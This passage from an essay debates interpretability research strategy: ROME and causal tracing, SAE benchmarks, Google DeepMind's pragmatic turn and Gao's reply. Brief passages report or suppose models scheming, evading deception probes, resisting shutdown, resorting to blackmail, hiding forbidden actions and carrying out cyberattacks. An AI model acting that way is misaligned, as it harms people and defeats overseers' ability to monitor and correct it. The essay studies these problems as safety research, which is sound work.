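Researchers had noticed a similar gap before SAEs became popular. A method called ROME changes a fact in a language model by editing the weights of one layer. Its inventors chose the layer with causal tracing, which is meant to find where the model stores the fact. In one example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the next word after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding noise to the words "The Space Needle" reduces this probability to 0.001. Researchers then restore the original activations in a few layers at a time and measure how much of the probability returns.

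In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used 652 facts known to the model GPT-J to test whether tracing predicts where an edit will work. They expected edits at layer 6, ROME's usual choice, to work better for facts that tracing placed there, but the correlation was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

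Edits at layer 6 were 99% successful on average, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, another model and other measures of success. They also tried erasing facts instead of replacing them, which one would expect to depend more on where a fact is stored. In all these variants, tracing explained at most about 3% more of the variation.

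Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing concerns where information is during a normal run, while editing concerns where a change can override it. An edit in one layer may override what several others contribute, so the tracing results could be right and still be useless for choosing which layer to edit. The experiment didn't test tracing against a known mechanism, because nobody knows where GPT-J stores its facts.

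It does weaken a common argument for explanations of this kind. Researchers often edit the place where they think a model stores some information, and treat a change in behaviour as evidence that they were right. ROME's edits were over 96% successful at every layer tested except the last, so a successful edit is little evidence that the fact was stored there.

### Four combinations

Linear probes come closest to passing both kinds of test. They almost perfectly detected both the known features in SynthSAEBench and harmful requests to a real model. In both cases, though, people trained the probes on labeled examples of what to detect, and the results provide little evidence about mechanisms.

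TopK SAEs passed a ground-truth test without a matching practical gain. A correct explanation can also fail in practice because the task is too easy. For example, a method that found exactly how a model represents gender could still do worse than deleting the gendered words from the biographies.

The opposite case, where a method succeeds in practice but its explanation is wrong, is easier to overlook. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes an example that Makelov and colleagues identified in 2024, in which an intervention changes a model's answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

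A small invented example shows how. Suppose a model that judges film reviews has two internal values, a and b. The value a is 1 for favourable reviews and −1 for unfavourable ones, but nothing later in the model depends on it. The value b is always 0 in normal use, but raising it would make the verdict more favourable. The model makes its actual decision elsewhere. Researchers now pick the direction in which a and b increase equally, and give an unfavourable review the value that a favourable one has along that direction:

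(a, b) = (−1, 0) becomes (0, 1)

Since b is now 1, the verdict changes. Researchers who only want to control the verdict have succeeded, but they would be wrong to conclude that the model normally uses this direction to judge reviews. Testing the method on a network with a known mechanism would reveal this mistake.

Most SAE designs have failed both kinds of test at least once. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs missed over 90% of the true features in the artificial data with unequal frequencies, and SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement on the 113 datasets Kantamneni and colleagues tried. Neither test measured whether SAEs help people discover concepts they hadn't thought of, so failing both doesn't rule out that use.

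### What a pass or a failure implies

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a single result should change someone's mind. Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that a new method tracks the real mechanisms of ordinary models. A method that does so passes a certain ground-truth test with probability 0.9, and one that doesn't passes with probability 0.2. After a pass, the probability that the method tracks real mechanisms is

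(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66

and after a failure it is

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.03 / 0.59 ≈ 0.05

For a downstream-task test, suppose the chances of passing are 0.4 and 0.1. The last two rows of the table each change one number in the ground-truth test. All the numbers are invented or calculated from invented ones.

| Test | Chance of passing if the method tracks mechanisms | Chance of passing if it doesn't | Probability that it does, after a pass | Probability that it does, after a failure |
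|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth test | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Downstream-task test | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Ground-truth test that handicaps good methods | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Ground-truth test that flatters bad methods | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.08 |

A pass is about equally strong evidence in the first two rows, but a failure is much stronger evidence in the ground-truth test than in the downstream-task test. A method that tracks mechanisms rarely fails the ground-truth test, so a failure is eight times as likely to come from a method that doesn't track them. In the downstream-task test, a method that tracks mechanisms fails 60% of the time, perhaps because a simple baseline is hard to beat or because the task doesn't depend on the mechanism. A failure there is only one and a half times as likely to come from a method that doesn't track mechanisms.

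Gupta and colleagues use similar reasoning when they call InterpBench a "worst-case analysis". The name is confusing, because they mean that its networks should be easier to explain than large language models, so a method that can't find the right circuits there is unlikely to work elsewhere. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make the same argument about SAEs tested on their artificial data. Both arguments hold only if a good method is very likely to pass the test.

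Doubts about realism make that less certain. InterpBench's unusually small gradients may handicap methods that would work well on ordinary networks. Gupta and colleagues didn't test SAEs on it because its small networks have too few features for the results to mean much. If a good method's chance of passing is 0.6 instead of 0.9, the probability that a method is good after it fails is 0.18, close to the probability after it fails the downstream-task test. Unrealistic networks can also be too tidy, as Tracr's are, which helps bad methods pass and makes a pass weaker evidence. Nobody knows how large either correction should be. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how many features real models have or how strongly these are correlated, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to imitate.

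The corrections matter most when the tests disagree. Suppose a method fails the ground-truth test but passes the downstream-task test, and that the two results are independent once we know whether the method tracks mechanisms. With the original numbers, the probability that the method tracks mechanisms is about 0.18, so its practical success probably has some other cause. If the ground-truth test handicaps good methods, as in the third row, the probability is about 0.46. Two researchers could therefore accept both results and still disagree about the method because one trusts the known network more than the other.

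## Should practical results decide what gets researched?

Researchers who agree about every test result so far can still disagree about what to work on next. Some think a project is worth their time only if it is likely to help with a practical task. Others think this standard would end the research most likely to explain how neural networks work.

Stephen Casper made the case for practical results in the 2023 essays mentioned earlier. If people want explanations of AI systems to help them find and fix faults, good explanations should already help with some of the faults in today's systems. Casper thought they rarely did, despite the field's many papers, and proposed judging its progress by whether it produced tools that engineers would want to use. Someone who understands a network should be able to predict how it will handle unusual inputs, edit it to change its behaviour, or replace it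 with a simpler program that does the same job.

The word "already" is the doubtful part of this argument, because a method may need years of development before it beats simpler tools. A field that applied Casper's standard strictly would drop the method before then, so the standard is fairer to mature methods than to new ones.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie was more sceptical. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) goes through the ways interpretability was supposed to make AI safer, and argues that most wouldn't work or that something else would work better. One hope was that auditors would catch a deceptive model by examining its internals. Segerie thought this was out of reach, and that preventing deception was more workable than detecting it. Segerie also thought too many people new to AI safety were choosing interpretability.

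Better tools would answer Casper's complaint but not necessarily Segerie's, because Segerie was comparing time spent on interpretability with time spent on other safety research. Later evidence partly counts against Segerie's view. In the audit by Marks and colleagues, SAEs helped teams find a hidden objective. But the teams also had the documents used to plant it. Nobody has yet used a model's internals to expose a deceptive plan that arose by accident and that other methods had missed.

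### The argument for proxy tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim at reverse-engineering networks almost completely. When it announced in December 2025 that it had given up this aim, it based its argument on four premises:

- Attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks have made disappointing progress.
- Today's models behave in ways that are worth studying because they bear on safety.
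- Researchers easily fool themselves unless they have a task that shows whether they are making progress.
- Research is more likely to succeed if it proceeds by steps that people can check, and it should pay off within about ten years.

The team concludes that one more researcher will usually do more good by working on proxy tasks, which stand in for a distant safety goal, than by trying to explain a network completely.

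This claim is about where one additional researcher should work. The team says that full reverse-engineering might succeed, that the work isn't useless and that it shouldn't stop. It wants the field to pursue reverse-engineering alongside other approaches. But the best choice for the next researcher depends on what everyone else is already doing, which the team admits it finds hard to tell. Its impression is that most people in the field follow their curiosity, which isn't the same as trying to reverse-engineer a network. If only a few are attempting that, one more could be very useful.

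The argument also depends on what a researcher wants. The team most wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, to turn out well. It thinks AGI might arrive within two to five years, so it especially values research that would be useful by then. Someone who wants to understand networks for the sake of science, or who is confident that AGI is far away, has less reason to hurry, but the team thinks even they should check their insights against objective tasks.

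### Has full reverse-engineering stalled?

The team gives several reasons for its disappointment. SAEs still reconstruct a model's activations with significant error, and some of that error is meaningful, because larger SAEs find concepts in it that smaller ones missed. Networks often compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes interventions hard to interpret. Models now write long chains of reasoning and use tools over many steps, which leaves much more to explain than a single predicted word. Some researchers have designed networks to be interpretable from the start, but the team sees no sign that this will become cheap enough for the most capable models.

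The team suspects that networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main factors in their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. It thinks interpretability's successes have come from the legible part, with little progress on the rest, which it is content to leave unexplained.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, published a reply four days later, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao disputes the claim that progress has been lacking. In 2022, researchers described a circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2. It had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and the researchers didn't try to explain the MLP layers. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, and a person can often understand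 the whole circuit in a day.

Gao's group also uses a somewhat stricter check than the one used in 2022. The check replaces everything outside a circuit with average values. If those averages come from prompts for the same task, they still carry whatever the prompts have in common, which may help the circuit. The group instead takes them from the whole range of text used to train the model.

However, the 2022 circuit came from an existing model, whereas Gao's group trained new models to be easier to interpret. Gao accepts that this makes the two circuits harder to compare, but guesses that the group could extend its techniques to existing models. Gao also says that neurons picked at random from the new models are generally not nearly as interpretable as those in the chosen circuits. This fits Google DeepMind's picture, in which part of a model is legible and the rest is messy, even though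 the new models were designed to be clear.

Much smaller networks are also hard to understand fully. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents models that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, trained on algorithmic tasks and offers as test cases for full understanding. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 and failed. GPT-2 Small, itself tiny by current standards, is about 270,000 times larger than the 432-parameter model.

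This is discouraging for anyone who expects to explain a whole language model soon. But Hilton thinks the ambitious side has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models and too much into partially understanding incredibly complex ones. If so, the field's slow progress is weaker evidence against full understanding than it looks, because few people have attempted it on models small enough that they might succeed. One commenter on Gao's essay wants to work up systematically, understanding one-layer models completely before moving on to two layers and then four.

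Google DeepMind lists superposition, the packing of many variables into shared dimensions, among the obstacles. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* also challenges the pessimism, arguing that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image classifier in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature where later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

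Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in a language model with 32 billion parameters have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a model's neurons by its most generous measure. Better tools and changes in how people build networks each account for part of the difference. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the old image classifier were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after some standard architectural improvements, with the same size and training data.

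Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on how many of a neuron's weaker activations count. If it's roughly right, the disappointments of 2023 to 2025 are evidence against SAEs more than against the prospect of understanding networks. But we could know what each neuron does without knowing how the neurons produce an answer together. Jonas and Kording's algorithm correctly sorted some of a chip's transistors by function but didn't explain the computation.

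### Will today's models tell us about tomorrow's?

Google DeepMind's second premise is easy to accept. Researchers who worry about models that recognise tests, cheat on their tasks or deceive people can now study real examples, which they had to imagine a few years ago. They have often learned something useful without a complete understanding.

Gao objects that AGI will probably look very different from current models, so safety researchers should prefer knowledge that applies more widely. Gao compares fixes that nobody understands to repairing broken software by changing vaguely relevant settings until it works again. Such a repair may fail at any time, and nobody will know why. People who understand why a safety approach works are more likely to know which changes would break it.

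The Google DeepMind team replies that if future AI is very different from language models, nearly all experimental safety research loses value, including most interpretability. It expects the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar to current ones, at least if they arrive soon. It also thinks people can't easily tell which basic findings will last. It gives superposition as an example of a topic that has stayed relevant for years and across different kinds of network. Ten months later, Cammarata argued that the classic evidence for superposition was an error. Even if Cammarata is wrong, it's clearly hard to know in advance which findings will carry over to future systems.

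Gao's other argument for understanding mechanisms is that two explanations sometimes predict the same outward behaviour. A model that is scheming, meaning that it hides its real aims until it has a chance to act on them, may behave exactly like a trustworthy one. This argument doesn't depend on how different future models are. Gao likens research on behaviour to finding a bug by adding print statements to a program. Each experiment reveals a little, and the overall picture can be misleading. With a debugger, which shows the program's internal state as it runs, programmers often discover that they had made several wrong assumptions.

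This is a good reason to want a debugger for neural networks. A debugger would also help with Google DeepMind's own investigation of shutdown resistance, where changing the prompt fixed the behaviour but couldn't rule out that the model also had some preference for survival. However, the argument is about how useful full understanding would be, not how likely anyone is to achieve it. Nobody has used a circuit to tell a scheming model from a trustworthy one, and Gao says that fully understanding networks "might not even be possible."

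A commenter on Gao's essay questions what full understanding of a model would mean. No one person could know everything about a model, because models absorb more detail from the world than a human mind can hold. Full understanding might instead mean that a person could answer any particular question given enough time. But to be certain of an answer, the person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network undermines it, which again requires all that detail. If full understanding only means more reliable answers than other methods can provide, the commenter sees little difference between the ambitious approach and the pragmatic one. The commenter still wants most of the ambitious research to continue, partly because it seems more likely to apply to very different AI systems.

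Another commenter defends the ambitious approach even in this weaker form. Many practical safety methods find a warning signal in a model and train or adjust the model until the signal goes away. This rewards a model for hiding the signal as much as for fixing the problem. For example, a model trained against a probe that detects deception may stop deceiving people, or it may start to represent deception in a way the probe can't read. People who understood the cause could correct it directly, and the commenter thinks their methods might also be harder to evade. The commenter believes current approaches could produce useful results in ten years, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Ten years is at the far end of the period Google DeepMind has in mind.

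Until recently, the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team was to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team's priorities shifted substantially over the previous year. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways to describe what a model is thinking at different levels of detail.

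This resembles Google DeepMind's change of course a year earlier, but the reasons differ. Google DeepMind was impressed by how much researchers could learn from reading a model's written reasoning, whereas Lindsey worries that this is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take. People investigating such incidents want to know what the model was thinking when it acted.

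Reading the model's reasoning has been one of the best baselines in practical tests. If models write down less of their reasoning, that baseline will get worse, and a method that lost to it in 2025 could beat it in 2027 without having improved. Researchers who dropped every method that lost in 2025 might then need one of them.

Two leading teams have moved away from full reverse-engineering, but this is only modest evidence that they were right to. Both work at companies that train the most capable models, so they encounter practical problems early and can examine new models before almost anyone else. Google DeepMind's team says it didn't change course to prove its worth to Google and that its approach suits people outside such companies too. Even so, if the companies' own teams are working on immediate problems, researchers elsewhere may have more reason to pursue speculative long-term research.

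### Does the feedback have to come from tasks?

Both sides think researchers need a way to tell whether they are making progress. Google DeepMind's team came to this view through its disappointing research on SAEs. It now holds that people should judge ambitious research like any other research, by its results on tasks. The team expects this to be one of its more controversial claims.

Gao thinks measures of understanding can provide the feedback. One of them tests written explanations of features. Researchers use a feature's explanation to predict how active the feature will be on each word, replace the real activations in the model with these predictions, and see how much worse the model performs. If the explanation is complete, the model should do about as well as before.

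The other is causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation of a circuit. Suppose the explanation is that an attention head records only whether the previous word was "Mary". Then swapping in the head's output from any other text where the previous word was also "Mary" should not hurt performance. Researchers make every swap, throughout the network, that should be harmless if the explanation is right, and check whether performance drops. If it does, the explanation is incomplete.

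According to Gao, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures devised so far, so they can improve a lot before anyone has to worry about reaching the top score. Gao compares this to research on AI capabilities, which advanced quickly on imperfect benchmarks even though nobody could define AGI precisely.

However, researchers can't use a test that every method fails to judge which of two methods is closer to success. They have to use weaker measures in the meantime, as Gao says, and those can mislead. Geng and colleagues found that the worse of two circuits sometimes scores better on faithfulness, a standard measure. The comparison with capabilities is also less encouraging than Gao suggests. A model that scores higher on a mathematics benchmark has solved more mathematics problems, which people wanted anyway, but few people want a higher score on causal scrubbing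 except as a sign of something else.

But Google DeepMind's rule also has a flaw, because work towards full understanding might bring almost no practical benefit until it is nearly complete. An exact account of a small model can't help anyone audit a large one, although it may be a necessary step towards a method that could. Gao expects progress to come in stages, with researchers learning from an interpretable version of GPT-1 how to make an interpretable GPT-2. If the early stages were judged by their results on tasks, a project that was on course would score as badly as one that would never succeed.

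The two sides are closer than they seem, because Google DeepMind asks only that a project aimed at understanding lead to a correct, non-trivial prediction about something outside interpretability. The team's example is a handcrafted input that fools the model, which someone who understood a circuit could design. Gao's small circuits could probably pass such a test today. Both sides could therefore agree to ask for surprising predictions about behaviour early on, and to require a method to beat simpler tools only once it is meant to be used.

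Jack Lindsey's practice of saving tasks for a final check doesn't fit neatly on either side. According to Google DeepMind's team, one project by Lindsey's team at Anthropic began with the question "What is the Assistant?", the Assistant being the character a chatbot presents to its users. After a month or two of trying things with no clear goal, the researchers noticed that the direction along which the model's activations varied most seemed to represent this character. This finding gave them their first task, which was to test whether holding the model at a high value along this direction would make it harder to manipulate without making it less capable.

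Google DeepMind accepts that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had started by looking for a task, but argues that Lindsey's team is a special case. The team was among the first to examine each new Anthropic model, so it had a good chance of finding something interesting wherever it looked, and its members have unusually good judgement about which leads to follow. Most researchers have neither advantage. Limiting exploration is sensible advice for a beginner, but good judgement is hard to recognise except by its results, and a researcher who always stops exploring after two weeks may never find out whether they have it.

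Lindsey's 2026 update is compatible with this way of working. A team can choose a subject because the answer will be useful within 18 months and still follow its curiosity while studying it, without a score to improve. The new priorities include basic research on how models think and on how training in one situation affects their behaviour in others.

### Discoveries that nobody planned

Many scientific discoveries proved useful in ways their discoverers couldn't have foreseen, so a field that requires foreseeable benefits may miss the most important benefits. David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, makes this case in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) with a story about Venetian glass. He was responding to Google DeepMind at a workshop.

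Bau offers the spectacles that glassmakers near Venice were making in 1600 as an example of pragmatic science at its best. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo heard about it in 1609, ground his own lenses and improved the magnification from three-fold to twenty-fold. From a bell tower he showed the Venetian senators ships fifty miles away, hours before anyone could have seen them by eye, and they doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, which had no such practical use, and saw moons circling Jupiter. That discovery helped change people's idea of the Earth's place in the universe.

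Bau believes that AI has created a similar moment, because for the first time people have a second example of intelligence to study, and can take it apart. They can therefore investigate what thinking, belief and meaning are, even if the answers have no practical use. But Bau thinks the most important interpretability research is the kind that helps people keep learning and understanding in a world full of capable AI, for instance by teaching them things that only AI systems have discovered.

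A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, but had struggled for years with the great questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and added some of this background to the essay. The corrected story supports a more modest conclusion, that Galileo had no practical task in mind but did have a question his observations could help settle. Google DeepMind asks for something close to this in a project about understanding.

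Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a bolder version of the argument in a comment on the Google DeepMind post. Ngo wrote that it's nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will change the world. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the effects of their theories, especially before they had thought of them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years would have made matters worse. Ngo suspects that thinking in terms of impact and comparative advantage itself steers people away from important science.

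The examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because the curious people who found nothing have been forgotten. They show that undirected research sometimes succeeds spectacularly, but they don't show how often, which a researcher needs to know when choosing a project. Rohin Shah, whom the Google DeepMind team credits with many of its ideas, replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work.

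This dispute stems from a broader disagreement about AI safety. Ngo distinguishes an engineering approach, which improves things without deeply understanding why, from a scientific one, which would let people know in advance that a solution will work. Ngo thinks people who rely on the engineering approach are counting on luck and could easily do harm. Shah expects their efforts together to reduce the risks substantially, and points out that "engineering" in Ngo's sense includes much of what most people call science. Evidence about interpretability methods can't do much to resolve this broader disagreement.

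Google DeepMind's team concedes to Ngo's side that undirected research may well produce the greatest breakthroughs and that some part of the field should do it. Its members disagree about how much there should be, but the team thinks there is already too much of it relative to its value, because people enjoy this kind of research most. The team also argues that persevering with a great idea is easy compared with knowing which ideas are great. It describes its two-week limit on exploration as a point for researchers to decide consciously whether to carry on. But in the same post it advises them not to extend the limit more than once without finding a task, a rule that would have stopped the project on the Assistant.

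Another commenter worried instead that curiosity was a main driver of the AI progress that safety researchers are now trying to make safe. Ngo answered that the early AI researchers were trying to understand intelligence, and that the field set this goal aside when it found that training larger networks improved benchmark scores faster. If that history is right, interpretability researchers could also make rapid progress on measurable tasks and still lose interest in the question they started with.

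### Where tests with a known answer fit

People on both sides can use ground-truth tests. Casper, who argued for judging tools by their usefulness, tested them on an image classifier with planted triggers. Google DeepMind says it changed course in 2025 partly because researchers had become better at planting realistic behaviours, which they can then study with a known answer.

One commenter thought the team should rely on such models even more. The team prefers to study problems that arise naturally in current models, but future models will differ from these in ways that people can partly predict. For example, prefilling a model's answer currently works very well for extracting secrets, but a more capable model might recognise the prefill. Researchers could train a current model to recognise it, then see whether methods that use the model's internals still work. This test could reverse the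 ranking of methods that researchers get from ordinary models. One of the post's authors agreed that planted behaviours suit a test this specific, but would choose a natural example whenever a good one exists.

Networks with known mechanisms could help the ambitious side resolve the main doubt about Gao's measures. A researcher could take a network from InterpBench and use causal scrubbing to score the true explanation and some plausible but false ones. If a false explanation scored as well as the true one, the measure would need fixing before anyone used it on a language model. This test would take far less effort than spending years improving methods against a faulty measure, which is roughly what happened with SAEs and reconstruction error.

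AlgZoo is useful for a different purpose. ARC knows what it trained each model to do but not how the larger ones do it, so explanations of those models can't be checked against a known mechanism. Comparing AlgZoo with InterpBench shows that how much progress has been made depends on the goal. There is good reason to be optimistic about finding the relevant parts of a model, since the best methods on InterpBench are already good at identifying which connections belong to a circuit. Work on complete explanations has hardly begun. On Hilton's account, a group that wanted to understand everything about a network couldn't do so for one with 432 parameters.

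Tests with known answers can't show whether a question is worth asking, so they can't set the field's priorities on their own. They are most useful before an exploration begins. Galileo's telescope had passed such a test before he turned it on Jupiter, because anyone in the bell tower could check his descriptions of distant ships when the ships came in. Critics who doubted that Jupiter had moons therefore could not dismiss the telescope as a toy. Curious researchers who first test their methods on networks they already understand would have a similar defence when they report something strange in a model that nobody understands.

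Researchers on a November 2026 project argued that individual neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work had assumed, and that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) then tried neurons on practical tasks. They chose neurons by reading what made them active and what they added to the model's output, without further training or labelled examples.

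The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had been trained further. Shone and Dunlap also used them to examine methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and found that most seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. If the researchers had used detection as their only proxy task and trained classifiers as the baseline, they would have found that the neurons usually did worse, and might have stopped there.

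## What should a paper have to show?

Researchers who disagree about which questions to study may still agree on what counts as evidence for an answer. In one of his 2023 essays, Casper complained that interpretability papers often offered too little evidence. Some researchers interpreted a method's output without testing the interpretation, which treats a hypothesis as a conclusion. Others presented a few hand-picked examples. Such examples show a method at its best, but people who rely on it need to know how it performs on average or at its worst.

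To avoid hand-picking examples of bad practice, Casper looked at every paper with "interpretability" in its title that was accepted to NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference. There were four, and Casper judged that none tested its method on anything of practical value. In one, the researchers called their results "obviously better" than the alternatives. Four papers are too few to tell how common the problem was, and they are now five years old.

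Reporting a number doesn't necessarily help. If researchers train a tool to minimise some error and then report that the error is low, they have mostly measured how well the training went. Casper also objected that teams usually invented their own tests, which let them choose ones that suited their methods, and called for shared benchmarks based on useful tasks.

Casper gives the example of researchers who generate a picture that strongly activates a neuron in an image classifier, see something like a dog, and guess that the neuron detects dogs. They then find that photographs of dogs activate it. Casper considers this too weak, because the neuron could be doing something more complicated, and is satisfied only when the researchers remove the neuron and test what happens. Removing the neuron gives better evidence, but it can also mislead. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose removal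 stopped only Donkey Kong, but it would have been wrong to conclude that those transistors were specific to that game.

### Judging papers by what people can do with them

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose a standard for whether a paper is useful. They call research actionable if it produces an insight about a model that leads people to make decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made, in pursuit of some goal outside interpretability.

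They rate research on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify an action. A remark that the findings "could inform safety research" rates low, and exact instructions for implementing a change rate high. Validation is how well the action has been tested. Proposals for checking scientific models before trusting their predictions are concrete but mostly untested. The AlphaZero study rates high on both, because skilled players learned the chess concepts that its researchers extracted. The 2022 paper on GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification rates low on both, because it recommended no particular action.

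Orgad and colleagues also give high ratings to methods for editing facts, including ROME. But Hase and colleagues found that the causal tracing behind ROME hardly predicts where edits work. A method can therefore be concrete and well tested even if one of the insights behind it contributed little. To find out whether an insight helped, someone has to take the action without it and compare the results.

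A companion post, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), explains the team's checklist for researchers. They should start with a specific problem, such as why a model makes up answers to medical questions, instead of with a plan to analyse attention patterns. They should say who could act on the findings, because a developer choosing training data needs different information from a doctor deciding whether to trust an answer. They should then propose an action, carry it out themselves and measure the effect, preferably on large models and natural data. To count as a success, the action should:

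- beat standard baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning;
- work in other settings and with other random seeds;
- leave the model's other abilities intact;
- come with explanations that the intended audience can use.

The item about baselines addresses what Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve", comparing interpretability methods only with one another. An SAE could steer a model better than every other SAE and still do much worse than a prompt, as AxBench found. Orgad and colleagues partly blame publication standards, because reviewers accept papers just for presenting a new method and may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering".

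If reviewers applied the preference for large models and natural data mechanically, they would penalize papers that use networks with known mechanisms, which are small and artificial. Those are the only networks on which anyone can check an explanation directly. Orgad and colleagues do accept simple settings as controlled testbeds, but they object to researchers who never move beyond them.

Orgad and colleagues want interpretability findings to be correct as well as useful. They keep faithfulness among their criteria, but define it more broadly than the usual score, which can misrank similar circuits. For example, researchers who say they have found the part of a model that compares items when it sorts a list should be able to intervene on that part and make the model swap two particular items, without disturbing anything unrelated. Orgad and colleagues also don't expect every paper to be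 useful immediately, and they describe exploratory research like the GPT-2 circuit paper as "imperative" for the field.

### How often do papers fall short?

As evidence of a problem, Orgad and colleagues cite a workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML 2025, another leading machine-learning conference. Of the submitted papers, 21.8% were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. These researchers had chosen a workshop with this theme, so papers in the field as a whole might do worse.

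We can't conclude much more than that from the figure. One reviewer's opinion was enough to flag a paper, so the figure depends on how many reviewers read each one. If every paper had three reviewers, and each independently flagged only 8% of papers, about 22% would have at least one flag (1 − 0.92³ ≈ 0.22). The call for papers of the Workshop on Actionable Interpretability (2025) also invited researchers to question whether actionability should be a goal, and a reviewer might reasonably have flagged such a paper without finding fault with it. New submissions had no rebuttal phase, so their authors couldn't answer the reviewers. The other 78.2% of papers weren't necessarily useful, since their reviewers might not have raised the issue.

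Reviewers would also need to agree on what a practical test is. Hullman objects that both Orgad's group and Google DeepMind leave the term "concrete task" too vague (*Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*). Hullman wants researchers to specify what is uncertain, what people can do about it, what information they have and how they will be scored. Without these details, nobody can tell whether a disappointing result comes from the method or the task.

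Suppose auditors must say which of 100 models had toxic training data, and 90 of the models are clean. An auditor who always answers "clean" will be right 90% of the time. If someone who used the available evidence perfectly would be right 92% of the time, no way of presenting that evidence can add more than two percentage points to that baseline. A study that finds no benefit is then little evidence about the method. Hullman recommends calculating this ceiling before choosing a task. The calculation has to include whatever the method reads from inside the model, because two models can give the same answers but differ internally.

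### Improvements that came later

Some critics say that interpretability has brought no major improvements to AI. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies with examples. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a new way to see what an image classifier was responding to, and used it to find a classifier that beat the best existing results. The discovery of induction heads, the pair of attention heads that continues A B C A B with C, helped researchers build better state space models, an alternative to transformers. Image models improved after researchers discovered the benefit of register tokens, extra positions in which a model can store information.

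Potts also argues that all major innovations in AI derive from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave, and counts even informal analysis as interpretability. That definition is too broad to answer skeptics, because someone who doubts the value of circuits or SAEs can agree that engineers should study their models. The specific examples are more persuasive, although Potts chose them because they were successes. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Mosbach and colleagues, who found that other researchers mostly cite interpretability papers for their ideas and seldom credit them with changes to training, architecture or evaluation.

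Potts conceded in August 2025 that interpretability had no success story in safety yet. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to examine the model's internals. Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, is closer to a success story.

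The benefit of discovering induction heads came from other people's later research on a different kind of model. Reviewers who insisted on a tested action would have had to reject the original discovery, so reviewers need some other way to tell a promising discovery from an empty one.

### New methods and new findings

Under the Google DeepMind rule mentioned earlier, a paper that presents a method needs baselines, and a paper that presents an understanding needs a correct, non-trivial prediction about something other than interpretability concepts.

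Suppose researchers think they have found where a model represents that it is being tested. They could report that an SAE feature labeled as being about tests affects the output. Google DeepMind would be more impressed if the researchers made a steering vector from prompts about tests and found that it changed how often the model resorted to blackmail. Anyone can check the second result without trusting the SAE or its labels.

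The team built the hybrid of an ordinary model and a reasoning model, described earlier, to explain what reasoning training teaches. They therefore had little need to show that comparing output probabilities was the best way to find differences between the two models. But they needed baselines for the hybrid's score, because without them readers couldn't tell whether recovering a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance was impressive.

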